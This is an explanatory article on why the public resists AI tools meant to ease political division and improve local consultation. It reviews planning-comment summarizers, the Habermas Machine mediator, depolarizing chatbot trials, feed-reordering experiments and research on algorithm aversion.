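# Public Opposition to Technological Solutions for Social Problems as a Constraint on AI Deployment

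## What it means for the public to reject an AI remedy

Public opposition to technological solutions for social problems is people's reluctance to accept a technical remedy, usually called a technological fix, for a problem that arises from how they behave or live together. Political hostility and distrust of government are two such problems, and developers now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems meant to ease both. Many people dislike these systems, including some that work as intended. This matters in practice because most of the systems need willing users. An online town forum, for example, cannot represent the town if half the residents avoid it, however good the software is.

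Planning authorities in England, for example, consult residents on the plans that guide local development. One such consultation drew more than 9,500 responses, according to Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations*. Planning officers write a short summary of each response, which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do far faster. In an early trial, a tool called PlanAI cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the British housing ministry's digital team. Five more planning authorities have since joined the pilot.

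*Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, describes two focus groups held in January 2025, one of ten members of the public and one of fourteen stakeholders from planning firms, residents' associations and public bodies. Low trust in AI was the most common theme in both. Participants feared that the AI tool would miss points, take sarcasm literally or favour one outcome, and that nobody could hold it to account. Some stakeholders disliked the idea of spending hours on a submission that a machine would condense in seconds and no person would read, and they expected this to discourage people from writing. Most of the public group still broadly supported using the tool, provided that staff stayed involved throughout and planners were open about how it worked and performed.

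Ten people recruited through a planning service's contacts can show which worries exist, but not how common they are. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults and found that, on average, people were less interested in joining a public discussion when AI rather than humans helped run it.

### Civic repair and the tools for it

Civic repair means efforts to restore trust and cooperation among citizens, and especially their ability to deal with one another when they disagree. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) draws on nearly two decades of designing public meetings for American local governments, and complains that officials collect residents' views but do little with them. Gordon says officials are slow to change because of growing anti-AI sentiment and a fear that listening to constituents would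 commit them to more accountability than they can sustain. This is one practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but it suggests that opposition can limit deployment even without protests, because officials who expect a hostile reaction may never try AI tools.

Much civic repair work aims to reduce affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two voters can want the same tax rate and still despise each other's parties. Researchers often measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer," asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference between the two ratings.

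Four kinds of AI tool come up repeatedly in this field. An AI mediator uses several people's views to draft statements they might all accept. A depolarizing chatbot talks with one person at a time to try to soften an extreme view or hostility toward the other party. Feed-reordering systems change the order in which a user sees social media posts, for example by moving hostile ones down. Comment summarizers, like the one in Cambridge, condense thousands of residents' comments into something an official can read. Whether people want these tools is a separate question from what the tools achieve.

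For understanding the objections, what a tool does to people matters more than the software inside it.

Some AI tools make or inform decisions about people, such as by ranking job applicants, scoring loans or advising on parole. A mistake harms an individual who usually had no say in the tool's use, so the natural worries are error, bias and the chance to appeal. Other tools, such as mediators and comment summarizers, help people talk to each other. They don't decide who gets a loan or a job, but they put a machine between citizens, or between citizens and officials, and people may wonder whether anyone heard them. A third group, which includes depolarizing chatbots, tries to change people's minds. The people they target may not think their views need changing, so the main concerns are consent and manipulation.

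These distinctions are not always clear in practice. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* describes how the city council in Nelson, New Zealand, used AI to count submissions for and against proposals in its long-term plan and to summarize the views in them. Staff drew on the summary to write the first draft of a report to councillors, then edited the report through many versions. Even so, a summarizer used this way does more than help people talk, because councillors may never see what it leaves out. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues more generally that compressing thousands of comments determines what institutions come to know. Reordering a feed helps with conversation when a user asks for a calmer one, but it is an attempt at persuasion when a platform does it silently in the hope of warming the user's feelings towards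 the other party.

People distinguish between uses of AI when they get the chance. In 2023 Britain's Department for Transport commissioned three workshops with 71 members of the public on two possible uses. Its report, *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), reports that participants were at first much more comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses than with AI drafting replies to letters, although both tasks involve the same sort of free text. The main reason was that they doubted AI could answer an emotional letter with empathy.

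### Four meanings of rejection

Public rejection of an AI remedy can mean several different things. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research mostly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that what people think of a thing, how they feel about it and how they act towards it do not follow directly from one another.

The mildest meaning of rejection is disapproval in a poll, which is not the same as a lack of support. *Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (Ha, Fan and Ostfeld, 2026) reports a representative survey of 2,158 Detroit residents from August to October 2025. Only 22% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but another 41% were neutral or did not know. Support also varied by use. 57% supported using AI to find missing children, 34% to help residents find government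 resources and 30% to manage the water system. Identifying crime suspects drew the most opposition, at 39%. The survey did not cover consultations, but the British transport workshops suggest that many people would have had no settled view on them, since most participants hardly ever thought about consultations.

A person can also decline to use the tool. In Cambridge this would mean not sending in a comment. In Detroit, 64% said they would probably or definitely not let the city use their personal records to make an AI tool more accurate. But the choice was hypothetical, and what people say they want (stated preference) can differ from what their choices show (revealed preference).

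Distrust of whoever deploys an AI tool is a separate reason for rejecting it, and improving the tool may not reduce that distrust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52% worry more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone more worried about the people using AI could accept a summarizer from the local library and refuse the same one from a technology company or an unpopular mayor.

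Finally, in organized opposition, people act together to stop a deployment through petitions, strikes, lawsuits, or pressure on a council before a vote. This takes far fewer people than a majority. A tool that 60% of residents would tolerate can still fail if a few hundred opponents fill the council chamber. Widespread disapproval may change nothing if nobody organizes it.

### How to read the experiments

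Unlike an ordinary poll, a survey experiment can distinguish objections to AI in a consultation from boredom with consultations in general. Researchers write descriptions that differ in one detail, randomly assign each respondent to read one, and compare the answers. Because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to that detail.

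Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people about twelve tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts and translating. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, three with AI in charge and three with a human in charge, and rated their interest in taking part after each one, for a total of 11,100 ratings. Interest was 0.30 points lower for the AI versions (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). Ratings of the deliberation's quality, which combined five questions about matters such as fairness and trust, were 0.29 points lower.

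Whether a gap of 0.30 points is large depends on how much the answers vary. The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Dividing a gap by the standard deviation gives a standardized effect size, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. Ratings of interest had a standard deviation of 1.98, so the gap is 0.30 / 1.98, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Ratings of quality varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.29, so the gap there is 0.29 / 1.29, or about 0.22. The two gaps are nearly equal in points, but the second is about 50% larger in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

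A small drop in average interest can substantially reduce attendance. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve and that the keenest 100 of every 1,000 people invited attend when humans run a session. If everyone's interest fell by 0.15 standard deviations and the threshold for attending stayed the same, about 76 would attend, roughly a quarter fewer. This calculation assumes that expressed interest translates into attendance, which it may not, but it shows why organizers who depend on a keen minority should care about effects conventionally called small.

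A conjoint experiment varies several features of an option at once. A researcher might show residents pairs of imaginary consultations that differ at random in who writes the summaries, who checks them, how long the process takes and what it costs, and ask which they prefer. After many such pairs, the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. If residents picked consultations with AI summaries 45% of the time and those with human summaries 55% of the time, averaged over the other features, then using AI instead of human summaries lowers an option's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points. The method is useful because it makes people weigh one feature against another. A resident who dislikes AI summaries may dislike a two-year wait more, and the researcher would not learn this by asking about AI alone.

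### The climate in 2026

General polls about AI set the background, and in 2026 the background in the United States is high use combined with low confidence.

Americans who use AI still want limits on it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online in July and August 2026. Respondents were not selected at random, but the researchers used quotas and weights to match the population. Seventy-two percent had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. The survey asked about decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would leave any of these decisions to AI without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% want no AI involved, depending on the decision. Some would accept AI as an assistant, including 34%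 for hiring and 26% for parole. Even among daily users, 48% say they are worried about AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania recruits its panel at random, which makes the panel a better guide to exact levels of opinion. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 18% of 1,320 respondents in June and July 2026 expected AI's impact on the country over ten years to be positive, 39% expected it to be negative, and 35% expected good and bad in equal measure. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Heavy users were evenly split, with 29% positive and 29% negative, while non-users were 9% positive and 54% negative. These figures don't show whether using AI makes people view it more favorably or people who already view it favorably use it more. The center's spring survey asked about government services, which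 is the closest any of these polls comes to civic repair, though not very close. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24% expected AI to make those services more effective, and the full results show that 31% expected the opposite.

Quinnipiac found more pessimism in September 2026, when 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the reverse. Part of the gap between that 53% and Annenberg's 39% probably comes from the wording, because Annenberg offered a middle answer and a third of its respondents chose it. Annenberg also asked about the country rather than daily life. Any single percentage given for opposition to AI therefore depends partly on the questionnaire it comes from.

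The pollsters agree less about the direction of opinion. Quinnipiac's 53% is close to the 55% in its March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), but well above the 44% of April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled this year after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Annenberg's general measure hardly changed over the four months between spring and summer, but opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Local projects can evidently lose support while general opinion stays stable, so a city should not use national sentiment to predict how residents will respond to an AI consultation.

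The word "AI" also makes public opposition harder to interpret. In a public dialogue that ran from November 2025 to May 2026, residents of Cambridgeshire tended to assume that what they knew of ChatGPT, including its errors, energy use and American owner, applied to any AI their council might use. ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), the University of Cambridge's account of the dialogue, reports that participants judged the projects differently once they saw that several were small, local and built for one task, which poll respondents are not told. Participants ended up cautiously optimistic, with conditions about human contact, choice and accountability, but they had given the dialogue days of their time and were probably more patient with the subject than most people.

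Opposition to AI in civic repair has four main causes:

- Some people doubt that AI can do the job, an objection that should fade if they see it perform well (a performance-based objection).
- Others hold that certain tasks belong to human beings however well a machine does them (a principle-based objection).
- Many care about how a decision comes about as well as what it is, and think a procedure unfair if they had no real chance to be heard by whoever decides.
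- And some dislike AI in politics in particular, whether it moderates a citizens' meeting or campaigns for a party.

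## What AI tools for reducing division do and achieve

People lose something by opposing an AI tool only if the tool works. Planners who refuse a comment summarizer give up the staff time it would save, and the PlanAI trial gives an idea of how much. The loss is harder to measure for AI mediators, depolarizing chatbots and reordered feeds, because their benefit, if any, is that people agree on more or dislike each other less. Researchers have tested all three on thousands of people. Most of the effects are small, and for chatbots it is not clear that the AI matters more than the arguments it presents.

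### How an AI mediator drafts a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through communication. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, explains how it works.

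Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A drafting model reads all the paragraphs and produces many possible group statements, for instance 32. A prediction model, which the researchers trained on earlier participants' rankings, then uses each member's paragraph to estimate how much that person would agree with each draft. The machine sorts these estimates into a predicted ranking for each member and counts the rankings as ballots in a simulated election.

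Suppose Asha wants 16-year-olds to vote in all elections, Ben wants to keep the age at 18, and Carol likes the idea but would prefer a trial. The drafting model writes three statements: lower the age for all elections ("lower"), keep it at 18 ("keep"), or lower it for local elections and then review the results ("trial"). The prediction model expects these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
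|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | lower | trial | keep |
| Ben | keep | trial | lower |
| Carol | trial | lower | keep |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. Ben and Carol prefer "trial" to "lower," and Asha and Carol prefer it to "keep," so "trial" beats both rivals by two to one although only one person ranked it first. Sometimes no statement beats all the others. For example, "lower" might beat "keep," "keep" might beat "trial" and "trial" might beat "lower." With three statements, the Schulze method then ignores the narrowest of these victories and uses the other two to pick the winner.

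After the simulated vote, group members in the experiments ranked several drafts themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. Ben, for example, might object that a review means little unless it can reverse the change. The machine used the critiques to draft new statements, which members also ranked. Each person then chose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

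The result depends heavily on the predicted rankings. If the prediction model misread Carol's paragraph and ranked "lower" above "trial," "lower" would win both its comparisons, and Ben would get the statement he likes least. Tessler and colleagues warn that such models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, so the errors could repeatedly fall on the same people. When the developers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election did the most to produce statements people endorsed.

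### How well the Habermas Machine mediates

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Some of the samples were convenience samples, made up of people who had signed up on a crowdsourcing platform, and one was demographically representative. The machine performed about equally well with both kinds.

AINews reports that researchers compared the AI mediation tool with human mediators by forming groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The human mediator and the tool each wrote a statement for the group, and participants chose between them. They preferred the tool's statement 56% of the time, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. They also rated the tool's statements clearer, more informative and fairer.

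This is a modest lead, since an even split would be 50%. The comparison was also with ordinary participants, and trained mediators might do better. The machine was much faster, though, taking seconds where people took several minutes. Its developers also put little emphasis on the margin. They see the main opportunity in quick, fair mediation at a scale no person could manage. A person who can read five paragraphs and summarize them fairly could not do the same with a thousand.

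Groups were less divided after the process, and their views converged more than those of groups that had discussed a question without a mediator, but the shifts were small. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports a talk in which an audience member asked about deeply polarized topics such as Brexit. Michael Henry Tessler, one of the machine's developers, replied that entrenched issues remained largely unaffected. A council might therefore find the machine more useful for a dispute over a cycle lane than for one over national identity.

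A mediator that looks for agreement could side with the majority, so the researchers examined how much each side's opinions influenced the final wording. After the first round, minority opinions had influence in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, their influence exceeded that proportion, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. The extra influence protects dissenters, but an official who read the statement as a measure of public opinion would overestimate how many dissenters there are. Designers can adjust the balance by changing the voting rule.

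The groups had at most five members, all in the UK, who interacted only with the machine and not with one another. This spares people the embarrassment of stating an unpopular view but gives them little chance to build trust. At the talk, Tessler accepted that the method was "minimally deliberative." *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) goes further, reporting Volpe's (2025) argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus.

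The developers of the Habermas Machine have not shown that it works for a whole town. Seeking approval from a thousand people at once might produce short, bland statements, and officials would struggle to check whether the machine had made up some of the opinions behind them. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters, and residents could inspect the statement at every level. This is still only a proposal, and it would not save participants any effort, because they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops (*Habermolt*, 2026).

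A group that rejects an AI mediator often would not get a good human one instead. Chris Summerfield, one of the AI mediator's developers, told reporters that surveys give only limited insight, while citizens' assemblies are often costly, hard to organize and small (Taipei Times, 2024). A committee of five loses little by refusing the AI mediator, because a person does nearly as well. For a consultation with thousands of responses, like the one in Cambridge, the realistic alternative is a survey or a summary. An AI mediator could give residents a draft to criticize and change, which neither of those does.

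### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Studies of depolarizing chatbots use "polarization" in several ways. Issue polarization often means how far a person's answer lies from the middle of a scale, which measures extremity rather than division. On a scale from 1 to 7, five people who all answer 7 get the highest possible score even though they agree completely. A chatbot can reduce issue polarization without changing affective polarization, or the reverse.

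*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomized trials with American adults, both using distance from the middle as the main measure. In the Ukraine trial, 811 people rated how much support the United States should give Ukraine, from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, the current level, because they were already in the middle. The others had up to six minutes to talk with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For a random half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade them toward 4, along with fact-checked arguments for that position. For the control group, it was told to confirm whatever they already thought.

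The persuading chatbot reduced the average distance from the middle by 0.39 points compared with the control, or about 0.42 standard deviations. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points. In the persuasion group, 33% of people moved toward the middle and 62% did not change their answer. In the control group, 9% moved toward the middle. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative narrowed by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58.

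A control chatbot that flatters people's opinions could exaggerate the result by making those opinions more extreme. That does not seem to have happened, since the gap in the control group barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84.

About a month later, Walter surveyed the same people again, using a different researcher's name and a new layout so that they would not connect the two surveys. Seventy percent responded, and the persuasion group's opinions were still significantly closer to the middle. People who had talked with the persuading chatbot said they understood their opponents better, but they did not like them more.

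The Ukraine trial could not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the arguments in it. Walter's immigration trial, with 838 people, compared three ways of delivering the same arguments. Some participants talked with the AI. Others talked online with a person from the other side of the issue, who had instructions to move them toward the middle and would earn a $1 bonus for changing their opinion. The rest read the list of arguments.

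| How participants met the arguments | Change in distance from the middle |
|---|---|
| Reading a plain text | −0.24 |
| Talking with the AI | −0.14 |
| Talking with a paid person | −0.10 |

The differences between the three are small enough to be due to chance. When Walter adjusted for people's starting positions and backgrounds, the plain text did slightly better than either conversation. Every group in the trial received arguments, so some of the movement might have happened anyway, because people chosen for answers away from the middle tend to give somewhat more central answers when asked again.

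Walter also found that people who said they had learned something new moved further toward the middle, particularly if they trusted the source. Whether they enjoyed the conversation was unrelated to how far they moved. The AI gave more arguments than the human persuaders did, a median of five against three, but within the AI conversations, people moved less when the AI gave more arguments. These are correlations, but they suggest that the facts accounted for most of the change and that the chatbot sometimes argued too much. Participants could also share a dollar with someone on the other side, and the average amount given was 20 to 25 cents in every group.

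On this evidence, a town that refuses a depolarizing chatbot could get much the same effect from a good leaflet if people read it, but getting them to read it may be hard. Walter paid participants and checked that they had read the text, which a town cannot do with a leaflet. Participants also enjoyed the AI conversation more than the text, which could matter more where reading is optional.

A chatbot's manner may matter as well as its arguments. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants rated four issues, including gun regulation and the budget deficit. Some then discussed the issue on which they held the most extreme view, either with a blunt chatbot that argued against them or with an attentive one that also argued against them but acknowledged their views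 and asked questions. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters. Hruschka and Appel measured issue polarization as distance from the middle of an 11-point scale, and affective polarization by asking how participants felt about someone who disagreed with them on the issue.

Both arguing chatbots reduced issue polarization by slightly under 0.3 standard deviations compared with the firefighter conversation. On a feeling thermometer, people who had talked with the attentive chatbot ended up warmer toward opponents than the control group by 0.23 standard deviations, and warmer than the blunt chatbot's group by 0.55. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them colder toward those who disagreed. A developer who measured only opinions would have missed the second effect. Hruschka and Appel took their measurements right after the conversation.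 They did not test a human or a plain text, so their results can't settle whether AI has an advantage over either.

### Chatbots with a party, and practice at arguing

Some researchers use chatbots to change how people see the two parties without trying to change their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Kim and colleagues expected the surprising combinations to have the most effect because a Republican who agrees with a Democrat, for example, does not fit the stereotype. They used AI partly because such conversations are hard to arrange between real people.

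Talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties by 5.3 points, compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, mostly because people felt warmer toward the other party. Talking to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mostly because people liked their own party less. Both count as depolarization on this measure, but someone who hopes to restore trust among citizens may not want the second result. Opinions on the issues did not change. When 1,627 participants answered another survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

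Making people practice an argument has had mixed results. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most did so with an AI chatbot, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Arguing for one's own view against a chatbot narrowed the gap between feelings toward the two sides by 0.33 standard deviations more than writing an essay did, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who argued against their own view, the chatbot had no such advantage, and those who used it reported less understanding of the other side than the essay writers did.

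The AI groups did no better overall, although a comparison group of 58 is too small to reveal a modest benefit. As a side effect, people who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay. Zhu and colleagues caution against treating AI dialogue as a "silver bullet."

### Reordering what people see

A system that reorders social media feeds can reach people who are already scrolling, without needing them to talk with a chatbot. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested one on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and could then change them for a week.

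A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by about 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added more flagged posts to the feed. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in their original order.

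People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on the 0-to-100 thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Either result alone would be weak evidence, because the true effect could be close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation when two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the warming matches about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. The effect sounds large by that comparison, but feelings have changed little in any one year.

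This is the best evidence that a tool for civic repair can work in ordinary life, since people were reading their own feeds at home. About three-quarters noticed no change in their experience. Their posting, sharing and time on X did not change significantly either, so a platform might be able to do this without losing much business. But the participants had agreed to install the extension. If a platform reordered every feed by default, its users would not have made that choice, and some might react differently if they found out.

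### From volunteers to a town

People who distrust AI may never sign up for a study of it, so the results of these experiments apply more to willing users than to the public. If a tool makes its users two degrees warmer toward the other party and a quarter of a town's residents use it, the town's average warmth rises by only half a degree. The gain could be smaller still if the residents who refuse are those most hostile to the other side. Kim and colleagues think that people with entrenched beliefs are unlikely to seek out a chatbot that challenges them.

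The other gap is evidence about long-term effects. The longest follow-up in these studies was a month, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended. Zhu and colleagues brought people back for a second conversation after two weeks, but nobody has tested regular use over a year. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effects, or people might tire of the conversations.

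Newer models could change the results. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that its developers now call dated, and the chatbot experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. A stronger model might find an argument that a particular person had not heard, which a fixed text cannot do. To test this, researchers would have to offer a current chatbot to some residents and a well-written leaflet to others, without paying either group, and include everyone in the results, whether or not they opened what they were offered.

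## Doubts about whether AI can do the job

Many people who object to AI in civic repair doubt that it is competent. Participants in the English planning focus groups, for instance, expected an AI tool to miss points in residents' letters. Showing people the tool's results may not reduce these doubts. When psychologists showed people the results of statistical forecasts, people often trusted the forecasts less afterwards.

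### Algorithm aversion

Statistical formulas often predict better than people do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations and found that formulas beat human forecasters. A later review of 136 studies found that formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Yet people often prefer a human's forecast. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that investigated why.

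In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. For each of several real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. In a practice round, some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, and some saw both. Others skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast that came close.

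Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, those who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of these 741 people saw it make smaller errors than the human. The pattern also appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when they chose between the model and another participant's forecasts.

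People seem to have learned more from the model's errors than from their own. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who skipped the practice round, and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

High expectations probably made this worse. In one of the airline experiments, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got 2. If residents expect near-perfect accuracy from a comment summarizer, a local newspaper report of one badly misread letter could reduce their trust in it more than the same mistake would reduce their trust in a planning officer.

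### Algorithm appreciation

The 2015 paper did not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers later cited it as proof that they do. Logg, Minson and Moore tested the general claim in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) by giving people identical advice under different labels.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Participants then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, and could revise their guess. Some read that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then settled on 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45.

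| What people estimated | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "other people" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's body weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether one person would be attracted to another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Even when predicting romantic attraction, people gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from a person. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict this result, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human-labeled advice 0.14 more weight, but people had given the algorithm-labeled advice about 0.12 more. These specialists overestimated public aversion to algorithms, which suggests that officials could too.

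In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Professionals were harder to persuade. Seventy people who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Planning officers and trained mediators might likewise resist AI tools, even where residents do not.

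These results are compatible with those of 2015. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, and Dietvorst's participants who had no practice round either preferred the model or were indifferent. The experiments suggest that people start out fairly willing to accept an algorithm's numerical estimates and become less willing after they see it err. Seeing errors cannot explain all of this reluctance, though, because people also turn down AI they have never seen make a mistake, for example in medicine.

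### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, offers a more general explanation. Its Capability–Personalization Framework holds that people prefer AI to a human only when they think that AI is better at the task and that the task does not require treating each person as an individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

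Qin and colleagues combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, covering 93 kinds of decision, from forecasting sales to diagnosing cancer. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) where coders rated AI as capable and personalization as unnecessary. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63), a medium effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of ratings of the human would be above the average rating of the AI.

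The paper's supplement splits the results into all four combinations. The figures below leave out eight extreme results. The last column gives the range in which the true effect in a new study would fall 80% of the time.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average preference for AI | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
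| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Failing one condition was enough to produce aversion, and failing both did not make it stronger. The ranges are wide, so a tool that meets both conditions could still face mild aversion. The framework predicts the average direction of opinion better than the reaction to a particular tool.

People were also more favorable to physical robots than to software, and civic tools are nearly always software. They were more favorable to AI when a study measured attitudes rather than behavior, and when each person judged either the AI or the human instead of comparing the two. By that pattern, a council that asks residents to choose between an AI summary and an officer's should expect a less favorable response than one that asks them to rate an AI summary alone. Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Jackson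 Lu, a coauthor of the paper, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each of the 93 contexts was. The ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI, which counts against the simpler theory that people accept AI for logical tasks and reject it for emotional ones.

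The main weakness of the evidence is that it relies on coders' perceptions instead of those of the original participants, who may have seen the tasks differently. The newest studies in the meta-analysis date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and none of them dealt with mediation or public deliberation. The importance of perceived capability is better supported than any single estimate of its effect, because *From Tools to Agents*, a separate meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people, also identifies it as a key influence on acceptance.

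### The fear of being treated as average

The importance of personal treatment is clearest in medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which people were less likely to use care from an AI than comparable care from a human, and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual than others resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalized, when the care was for someone else, and when AI only supported a human's decision.

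A dispute about these experiments shows how much this worry matters compared with accuracy. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that in three of the experiments people preferred the AI when it was more accurate. Average ratings in those cases ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the AI. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, and in their conjoint experiment it mattered slightly more than accuracy and far more than price.

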